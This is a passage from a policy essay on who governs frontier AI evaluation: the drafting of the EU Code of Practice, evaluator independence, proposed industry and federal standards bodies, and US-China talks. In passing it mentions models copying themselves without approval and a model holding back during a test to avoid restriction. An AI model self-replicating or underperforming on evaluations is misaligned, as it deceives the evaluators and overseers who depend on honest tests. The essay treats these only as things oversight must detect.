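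The network's record only partly supports the view that agreement forms on items that demand little of anyone. The NAAIMES guide recommends that evaluators compare automated marking with human judgement on a representative sample, and document every change they make while refining a test. This work costs money, but the guide is addressed to outside evaluators, many of whom are not in the network, and following it is voluntary. The institutes also had a legitimate scientific reason to begin with automated tests, because methods for testing agents are less settled. The AI Security Institute reports that the members will now give particular attention to agents.

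Saeri's panel is harder to reconcile with a simple rule about cost. Its experts agreed widely that developers of general-purpose AI bear the highest level of responsibility, which would be expensive for those companies if acted on. But an anonymous answer has no consequences for the expert who gives it, even if she works for one of them. A more accurate rule would be that people agree easily when they don't have to pay for what they agree to. To test this, a Delphi could ask participants to rate each practice twice, once as good practice in general and once as a duty on their own organisation from next year. If 95% supported a practice in general but only 55% would accept it for their own organisation, adopting it would still require bargaining.

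### How the EU drafted its Code

The EU's AI Act placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models from August 2025 and called for a Code of Practice to be ready by 2 May of that year. Providers who didn't sign the code would have to persuade the European Commission in some other way that they complied with the Act.

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The roughly 1,000 participants included model providers, companies that build on their models, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. They commented in writing and attended online meetings, while the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts.

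Some of the 13 appear elsewhere in the literature on standards. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, leads the International AI Safety Report. Marta Ziosi co-wrote the Oxford study of standards bodies, and Anka Reuel worked on both *Audit Cards* and *Evaluation Cards*. This overlap is some evidence of an epistemic community in Haas's sense. These experts brought detailed knowledge of evaluation to the drafting, but they may also have shared assumptions that a trade unionist or a bank supervisor would have questioned.

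The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The Commission missed the May deadline and published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. The text has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the one on safety and security is only for providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk".

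Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework for managing these risks, assesses each model against it, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing the model. It sends the AI Office a report on the model and keeps the report up to date. It also reports serious incidents by deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of serious harm. These deadlines are fixed, but the company sets its own risk tiers.

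Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to other parts, including the copyright rules. Google signed while warning publicly that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe. Signing despite such reservations is to be expected in a bargain, since a company can think parts of a text are mistaken and still prefer it to the alternatives.

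### Two provisions through the drafts

The list of systemic risks and the rules on outside evaluators changed in ways that pleased different people.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | The same four |
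| Outside evaluators | Independent experts to assess risks where appropriate | Outside assessment before release, with exceptions | Outside evaluation before release, with exceptions |

Large-scale discrimination was on the main list at first. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider. The final text requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they look for further systemic risks, but lets each company decide whether any of these risks is systemic. A company must always assess whether its model could help with a cyberattack, but it can conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

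The chairs may have had a legal reason. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and far simpler systems already discriminate when they screen job applicants or borrowers. But the Act's preamble mentions discriminatory content in its discussion of systemic risks, so the law did not require the change. Saeri's later Delphi study gives the critics some support. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% or more for each of its 24 risks, including discrimination, even if governments and companies took reasonable precautions. Its definition of catastrophe covered severe damage to rights and democracy as well as deaths and financial losses.

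Automated AI research is also no longer listed as a separate risk, but it remains among the model capabilities that companies have to consider when they look for sources of risk. This is closer to a reclassification than a deletion, though it would look like a deletion to someone who compared only the two lists.

The rule on outside evaluators became stricter during drafting. The first draft left room for companies to decide when independent experts were appropriate. By the third draft, companies normally had to get an outside assessment before release, and the final text kept this requirement with two main exceptions. A company is exempt if its model is as safe as, or safer than, another that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow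 for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

The second exception makes the duty depend on how many evaluators exist. If five developers each want a three-month evaluation before release and only two qualified organisations can each do one at a time, at least three developers will have to wait or use the exception. The number of evaluators could therefore affect the amount of outside testing as much as the wording does.

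### What the critics say

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that the process gave large technology companies privileged access. Model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, while many other participants had to submit questions through an online tool in crowded meetings and vote on which ones the chairs would answer. The groups linked this access to a weaker text, particularly on fundamental rights.

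Access was unequal, and this had a basis in law. The Act lets the AI Office invite providers to participate in drawing up a code and says that civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The evidence that unequal access weakened the text is less clear. The change to discrimination fits that claim, but the stricter rule on outside evaluators doesn't, because companies that could dictate terms would be unlikely to give outsiders access to their models before release. The companies may have used their influence on something they cared about more, such as copyright, but then the drafts would be evidence of a bargain rather than of control by one side.

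Industry critics, by contrast, argued that the drafts went beyond the Act and that providers, who would have to follow the Code, made up only about 4% of the participants. The text of the Act gives some support to the first complaint. It requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate, which leaves providers more choice than the Code does. But a code that only repeated the Act would have given no guidance on how to comply with it, and providers could decline to sign.

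The 4% figure, which would be about 40 of 1,000 participants, is a poor measure of influence because participants did not vote on the text. Those 40 also had their own workshops, and the Code's success depended on providers signing it. A campaign group would have embarrassed the Commission by refusing to endorse the text, but if Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all refused to sign, the Code might have covered few of the leading models.

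Legal scholars object that the process had no proper procedural rules and that academics took the place of standards specialists. The first complaint is largely fair as far as the Act goes, since it doesn't say how the drafters of a code should weigh comments, whether they must give reasons for rejecting one, or how participants can appeal. A standards committee is slower, but its members know what counts as an objection and when the chair has to deal with it. The second complaint is accurate about who was appointed, since most of the 13 came from universities and research institutes, but it is less clear whether this was a mistake. Committee veterans know how to word a requirement so that two auditors will read it the same way, but the Oxford interviews suggest that few of them work on the most advanced models.

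Defenders of the Code reply that the chairs had to talk to providers at length because providers knew what was feasible, and that the chairs had to produce a text providers would sign. They can point out that most leading Western developers accepted the text, which still includes outside evaluation. This is a reasonable defence of the outcome, but it doesn't address the complaint about procedure. The chairs could have held the same workshops and published minutes, or given civil society groups workshops of the same length.

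Abdu and Jacobs object that the companies that make and sell AI are also among the leading designers of the evaluations that people treat as standards. Unlike those evaluations, the Code came at least partly from a deliberative process. But the independent experts accepted some of its clauses to get signatures, so it would be misleading to describe every clause as their judgement.

### What a change between drafts can prove

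Both sets of critics point to changes in the text as evidence of who had influence. If a company asks for a change in January and it appears in March, the company may have caused it. The chairs may have found the argument convincing, which is what consultation is for. Other participants may have asked for the same change, or the Commission's lawyers may have insisted on it. Drafters also sometimes put demanding language in a first draft because they expect to give some of it up.

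Counting successful requests can give a misleading picture of influence. Suppose companies and civil society groups each make 20 requests, and the chairs accept 12 from the companies and six from civil society. The companies seem twice as influential. But if ten of the companies' requests only correct technical errors, and the chairs accept nine of those, then the chairs accept just three of the companies' ten requests about substance. If all 20 requests from civil society are about substance, both sides succeed 30% of the time on the matters in dispute. The companies' higher total would reflect their knowledge of the technology, which is the reason for consulting them.

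Comparing drafts can also miss influence on the first draft. Drafters who expect the main developers to reject a mandatory halt to training may never propose one, in which case the companies have shaped the text without contacting the drafters. A campaign group has the same influence when drafters leave out a weaker clause because they expect the group to protest.

Comparing drafts shows what changed and in what order, which is enough to test some claims. It shows that the protection against discrimination became weaker between November and March, but that the process as a whole was not a steady dilution. Finding out why the text changed would require a log of requests, the chairs' reasons for accepting or rejecting each one, and notes from the private workshops. The AI Office could also have asked the 13 drafters, in an anonymous questionnaire before and after each consultation, what they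 would write in each clause if signatures didn't matter. If their views had changed along with the text, persuasion would be the more likely explanation, but if only the text had changed, they had probably made a concession.

### The Code since August 2026

In the Code's first year, companies followed it mainly because they wanted to be on good terms with the Commission. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Dropping a commitment is therefore riskier for a signatory now.

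People outside the companies have begun to use the Code as a reference. NAAIMES cites its requirement that evaluations be reproducible and valid both within the test and beyond it. That requirement puts a principle from the network's list into a document with legal consequences. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) offers a public system for collecting evidence on models under the Code. Two AI models grade the answers, and as a check, two people graded 96 items without seeing the models' grades. This kind of testing is cheap enough for a university to repeat on many models, though outsiders can run it only on what a company has made available.

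The companies' own assessments are harder to examine. The Code requires companies to send the AI Office a full report on each model, but to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission can therefore see whether a developer searched seriously for an outside evaluator or waited out the 20 days. A campaign group that lost the argument over discrimination in 2025 usually cannot see whether any company has since treated discrimination as a systemic risk.

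## Independence and who holds the final decision

The campaign group has to rely on the AI Office to read the companies' full reports. Most plans for overseeing frontier AI give someone a similar role, such as a government institute, an auditor or a standards body, and nearly everyone agrees that whoever holds it should be independent. But a technical expert can depend on a developer or a government in at least five ways: either may pay her, appoint her, decide what she sees, offer her next job or control what she publishes. She can be independent in one of these ways but not in the others.

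### Five kinds of dependence

The US government funds its own institute for testing AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so its staff don't rely on a developer for their salaries. The centre has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials also said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think the change could bring the centre more attention and money. It may need both, since its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

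*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in April the government hired a new director for the centre and fired him within days because he had once worked for Anthropic. A rule against hiring from developers would reduce divided loyalties, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how to test models. After a sudden dismissal, the next director also learns that the job may last only as long as the administration is content.

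When a company appoints its own auditor, the result can be biased even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model's true success rate on the cyber test is 6%, and five auditors use different methods that give 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 8%. The clause requires safeguards above 5%. If a public body assigned the auditor at random, the model would need safeguards three times out of five. A company that knows the auditors' methods can hire one whose result would be 4% or 5% and avoid the safeguards every time.

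Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. To test a remedy, the researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of random assignment. The results do suggest that a company can pay for an audit without controlling the auditor.

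A company can influence evaluators it doesn't pay by controlling what they have access to. METR and Redwood took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI selected the records they saw. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report on one model may therefore lose access to the next, and that risk can affect what she writes even if no company threatens her.

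Experts' later jobs are harder to regulate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) advises on carrying out California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and lists its contributors' later moves. One writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. The notes say that all three finished their work on the project first. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job changed what they wrote, and readers can take the moves into account because the report disclosed them. A one-year ban on joining a developer after leaving an institute would reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, but it would also make the institute's jobs less attractive to good evaluators.

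### Advising, drafting and deciding

The importance of an expert's dependence varies with her authority. A government can ask experts for advice and write the rule itself. It can let experts draft the rule and then accept or reject their text, as the European Commission did with the EU's Code. Or it can let experts decide, so that the threshold they set binds developers without anyone else's approval.

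How much control someone gains from the power to accept or reject a draft depends on what happens after a rejection. The political scientists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this problem in 1978. Suppose a minister thinks the cyber threshold should be 5%, while the drafters prefer 10% and propose it. If she rejects their draft, companies will go on using the 12% they chose for themselves. Since 10% is closer to 5% than 12% is, she accepts the draft, and the drafters get the threshold they wanted.

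Now suppose the law applies a threshold of 4% until the minister approves another. She will reject anything above 6%, because 4% is only one point from her ideal of 5%, so the drafters' best proposal is 6%. She has the same veto in both cases, but the second gives her far more influence. A parliament can therefore gain more from choosing a strict default than from reserving the final decision, much as fixing a limit in advance worked better than a veto in the delegation model. However, a default that is too strict blocks harmless models until the drafters and the minister agree.

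### The Hassabis plan and its model

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a US standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be a public-private body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. It would write tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and work with government laboratories on those that affect national security. It would also set the benchmark scores that make a model "frontier-class". Models below that level, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

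Developers would at first volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". That is a maximum, so a company could allow only three. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis wants the body to update its tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually to write secret ones without the developers' help. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

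In the essay, the board only "includes" independent technical experts and people from open-source AI. The idea of an independent majority comes from an interview in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026), where Hassabis imagines winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, serving with representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Who would choose them is still undecided.

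A bare majority of independent members may offer little protection. Suppose a board has 15 members, of whom seven represent industry and vote together, so they need one more vote to win. If each of the eight independent members has a separate 10% chance of agreeing with them on a disputed question, industry wins about 57% of the time. With five industry members and ten independent ones, industry needs three more votes and wins only about 7% of the time, but the board has fewer people who know how the companies work.

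Hassabis takes the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. This non-profit body polices American brokers, the firms that buy and sell investments for customers. The brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. Nearly all brokers that deal with the public have to belong. FINRA drafts rules, and the SEC reviews them and decides whether to accept them, usually after inviting public comment. FINRA also decides individual cases, but a firm it punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

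FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from industry, but the Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change over time and move the board away from public priorities. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said its fines were too low and that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. For example, if compliance costs $20 million a year and a firm that breaks the rules has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $80 million before compliance is cheaper.

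Kahn also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted". FINRA applied the label to no one in the first year, while SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved it. That number is open to argument, because SLCG advises law firms in investment disputes and relied on its own reading of public records. Still, these complaints concern a body with compulsory membership and a public supervisor.

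### An industry authority without a supervisor

The developers' own plan would keep the industry funding but have no government supervisor. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

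The planned body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers were undecided. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by 4 December, so the authority is most safely treated as a plan.

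Without a public supervisor, the authority would lose most of what makes FINRA more than a trade association. For one thing, nobody could make a company join or stay. Suppose the three founders would leave if the authority set its cyber threshold below 3%, 5% and 10% respectively. To keep all three, the authority couldn't go below 10%. If the law required membership, a supervisor could approve 5% over the third company's objection.

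Nobody outside the authority would review its rules either, and a company or campaign group with a complaint would have no public agency to hear it. The founders, as competitors, would also risk an antitrust case if they agreed to delay their products. American courts have been more willing to excuse such agreements when a regulator supervises them, so a coordinated slowdown, one of the more ambitious parts of Hassabis's plan, would be legally riskier for a body that answers only to its members.

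#### The industry's case

The companies can reply that they asked for federal oversight first. According to Stan's account of a report in The Information, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. If the alternative is several more years with neither an authority nor a supervisor, an unsupervised authority may be better. It could begin testing in months, with staff and computing power that CAISI can't afford on $10 million a year. It is also better suited than a legislature or a traditional standards committee to tests that need replacing every quarter.

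Recent government action has also given companies a reason to want fixed rules. In June the Commerce Department placed two of Anthropic's models under export controls days after their launch. TechCentral reports that Anthropic had to disable both worldwide overnight. It restored them after about two and a half weeks of negotiation, and complained that there was no protocol for the process. Under a standards body, the company would know the tests beforehand. A published protocol would make another shutdown less likely, but one could still happen because the government would keep its export powers.

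Distance from government may protect the evaluators from political pressure. An industry-funded authority could publish a finding that embarrassed the White House, which CAISSI's staff might hesitate to do. People who fear that the administration will politicise safety testing therefore have some reason to prefer a private body, at least until a more independent public one exists. A working authority could later hand its tests and trained staff to a public agency, much like the move from voluntary to compulsory testing that Hassabis proposes.

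#### The critics' case

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that the dispute was always over who writes the guardrails for AI and whose interests they protect, not whether AI needs them. Cohere competes with these companies, so he has an interest in the answer. But his point holds even if the large developers act in good faith. They can choose tests that they already know how to run, and a smaller competitor then has to buy equipment and hire staff to meet a standard it had no part in writing. Exempting models below the frontier helps start-ups only until their own models reach it.

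Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects to any voluntary rules. He points out that comparable international bodies in finance worked because countries and banks that ignored them faced real consequences. Without consequences, he says, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". He also fears that a process limited to companies would let governments appear to be acting when they are not. On this view, a weak authority could leave the public worse off than no authority, because a legislature that believes the problem is solved will stop working on it.

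Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical argument for starting with voluntary testing but wants a clear route to compulsory testing, with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. The planned authority has no such route. To make testing compulsory, its members would have to ask a legislature to remove their own power to leave.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo are likely to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. TechCentral makes a similar point about Africa, whose governments would have no say in a body that could decide which models reach their markets. The article also argues that the public is unlikely to trust evaluators who measure what companies and security agencies fear but leave out jobs, privacy and inequality.

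The industry makes a persuasive case for building tests now, but a much weaker one for letting the body that builds them also decide how much risk is acceptable. Neither speed nor expertise entitles a company to make that choice for other people. If FINRA's critics are even partly right, public supervision would not guarantee strict enforcement, but removing it would take away the main way to correct lax enforcement.

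### A federal agency, auditors and embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei wants a public agency to hold the final decision. In June he called for a federal body like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with statutory power to block unsafe models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI broadly agree that outsiders should test frontier models before release and that an overseer should be able to limit access to dangerous ones. They disagree mainly about who should have that authority.

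An agency with legal power would still depend on developers' knowledge. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX airliner. Some FAA officials did not know how far Boeing had extended the role of flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An AI agency with the power to block a model but without its own evaluators could be in the same position.

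Auditors have a much smaller role under the White House Accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the external auditor as one of the Accord's four layers of control, but the company hires that auditor, and the independent committee that reviews compliance is part of the company's board. Directors who don't work for the company may be freer than its managers to criticise it, but they still have duties to its shareholders.

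Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI task force, suggests that auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Jay Clayton has said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). Neither arrangement gives auditors a way to warn the public if a board ignores them.

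Ziosi, Singer and colleagues call California's SB 53 a "trust but verify" law, because public bodies have powers to check what companies disclose about their own safety practices. Companies must also disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire one. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The value of verification depends on whether a state has people who can do it, and Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

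An embedded evaluator works inside a company, with access closer to that of its staff. METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI were a short version of this. A longer stay would let evaluators watch a model during training and learn which questions to ask. It would also make them colleagues of the people they are assessing, and Kwak's work on cultural capture suggests this could change their outlook even without payment.

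The table compares these arrangements but leaves out whether evaluators could later work for a developer, because none of the plans clearly settles this.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints | Who grants access | Who controls publication | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | Undecided | Developers at first, later a condition of US release | Undecided | Advises at first, later decides under federal oversight |
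| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Probably its members | Probably its founders | Developers | Undecided | Would set standards for members; enforcement undecided |
| Amodei's federal agency | A matter for Congress | Probably the government | The law | A matter for Congress | Decides, and can block a model |
| Government institutes (CAISSI, AISI) | Taxpayers | Government | Developers, by agreement | Government, within agreements with developers | Advises |
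| Auditors under the White House Accord | The company | The company | The company | Probably the company | Advises the board |
| California's SB 53 | Companies for their own checks, the state for its own | Companies and the state, each for its own staff | Partly the law | Companies must publish some material | Companies choose practices within the law |
| Embedded evaluators (METR and Redwood at OpenAI) | No fee from OpenAI | Agreed between them | OpenAI | OpenAI could redact | Advises |

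Every arrangement in the table depends on developers or on the government of the day. Amodei's proposed agency comes closest to independence from developers, but a president who could dismiss its head at will might control it more tightly than any company could. It is also the only arrangement that would need a new federal law from the start. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

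### Talks between the United States and China

International negotiations have a wide gap between expertise and authority. The people who can test a frontier model mostly work for developers and government institutes, and they can't commit a state to anything. That authority belongs to ministers and diplomats, few of whom could tell a sound test from a poor one.

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their statement did not bind any government. In May, Chinese and American officials held their countries' first formal talks on AI in Geneva. Diplomats and a White House security official led the delegations. The officials had more authority than the scientists, but they did not agree on any test or threshold.

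Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They could make that promise without measuring anything, but a promise to restrict models that can copy themselves would require someone to say which tasks count as copying, how often a model must succeed at them, and whether it was holding back during the test.

Evaluators can lose their independence when they move closer to political leaders. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official said coordination problems had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The move might well make those officials more useful in a negotiation with China. But if they then reported that an American model had failed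 a test, Chinese negotiators and Americans outside the administration would have more reason to wonder what the White House had left out.

One way to connect the two groups is a written mandate. Before the talks, each government could authorise its delegation to accept any cyber threshold between, say, 3% and 6%, and to settle the test itself. The scientists would negotiate within that range and go back to their ministers if they needed to leave it, which is faster than asking for approval of every clause. But if a mandate leaked, the other side would learn how far the delegation could move. The Chinese would have no reason to accept 3% if they knew that the Americans could agree to 6%.

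Secrecy limits what the scientists can do even with a mandate. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that tests of frontier models can produce findings that are national security assets. Each side might learn from a joint cyber test how to attack the other. The two sides could instead practise their method on an older model that anyone can download. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, has released its latest model openly, so American evaluators can test it without the company's permission. Chinese evaluators have no similar access to the closed American models.

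Agreement on a test would also leave disagreements about policy unresolved. TechCentral reports that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, thinks security comes from broad access to AI rather than technical barriers. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall them. An American who prefers to keep dangerous models closed could accept the same test result as Tang and draw the opposite conclusion about whether to publish the weights. Their governments would then have to bargain over openness, however many more times the experts met.

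### Which remedy for which problem

No single reform fixes all these faults. Adding independent members to a board does little if evaluators see only the records a developer selects. Giving evaluators access to all the records also does little if everyone accepts the same questionable test.

Rival experts and audits can help counter filtering. A second evaluator with separate access, and preferably an interest opposed to the developer's, can look for what the first one missed or left out. A full second evaluation may double the cost, but rechecking a sample is cheaper. If 20 of 200 recorded runs are false, rechecking 20 runs at random will catch at least one false run about 89% of the time. Rechecking can expose false records but not tests that the company never disclosed. Each extra person with early access to a model also increases the risk of a leak, and the Council on Foreign Relations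 article predicts that a body with access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

Audits are less useful for catching imported assumptions, because two honest evaluators may share them. Publishing the assumptions that change the verdict, along with any dissents, can help. Ministers can then see that competent people disagree, and on which points. But a company or foreign government can quote a dissent against the standard, and an expert who hopes to work for a developer later may keep quiet if her name will be on it. Anonymous dissents would protect her, but readers could not then check whether she had a conflict of interest.

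The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes separating the funding as well. Only neutral, non-industry funders would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Evaluation would be a third, separate function. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest but require a larger public budget. Companies would still have some influence over the standards, because they would choose which testing equipment to build and drafters tend to regulate what someone can already measure.

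Thresholds should be set by an elected body, or by a public body that elected politicians appoint and can hold to account, because a threshold determines how much risk other people will bear. Such a body will sometimes be slow or badly informed, and a government may use it to help a favoured company. A parliament could limit the delay by setting a range in law and letting evaluators adjust the threshold within it as their tests improve. But if the range is 3% to 6% and a corrected test doubles every model's score, a 6% threshold becomes as strict as a 3% threshold was before, and someone has to be able to change the range quickly. Giving evaluators that power would let them set the acceptable risk, so the public body would need to keep it and employ enough technical staff to know when to use it.
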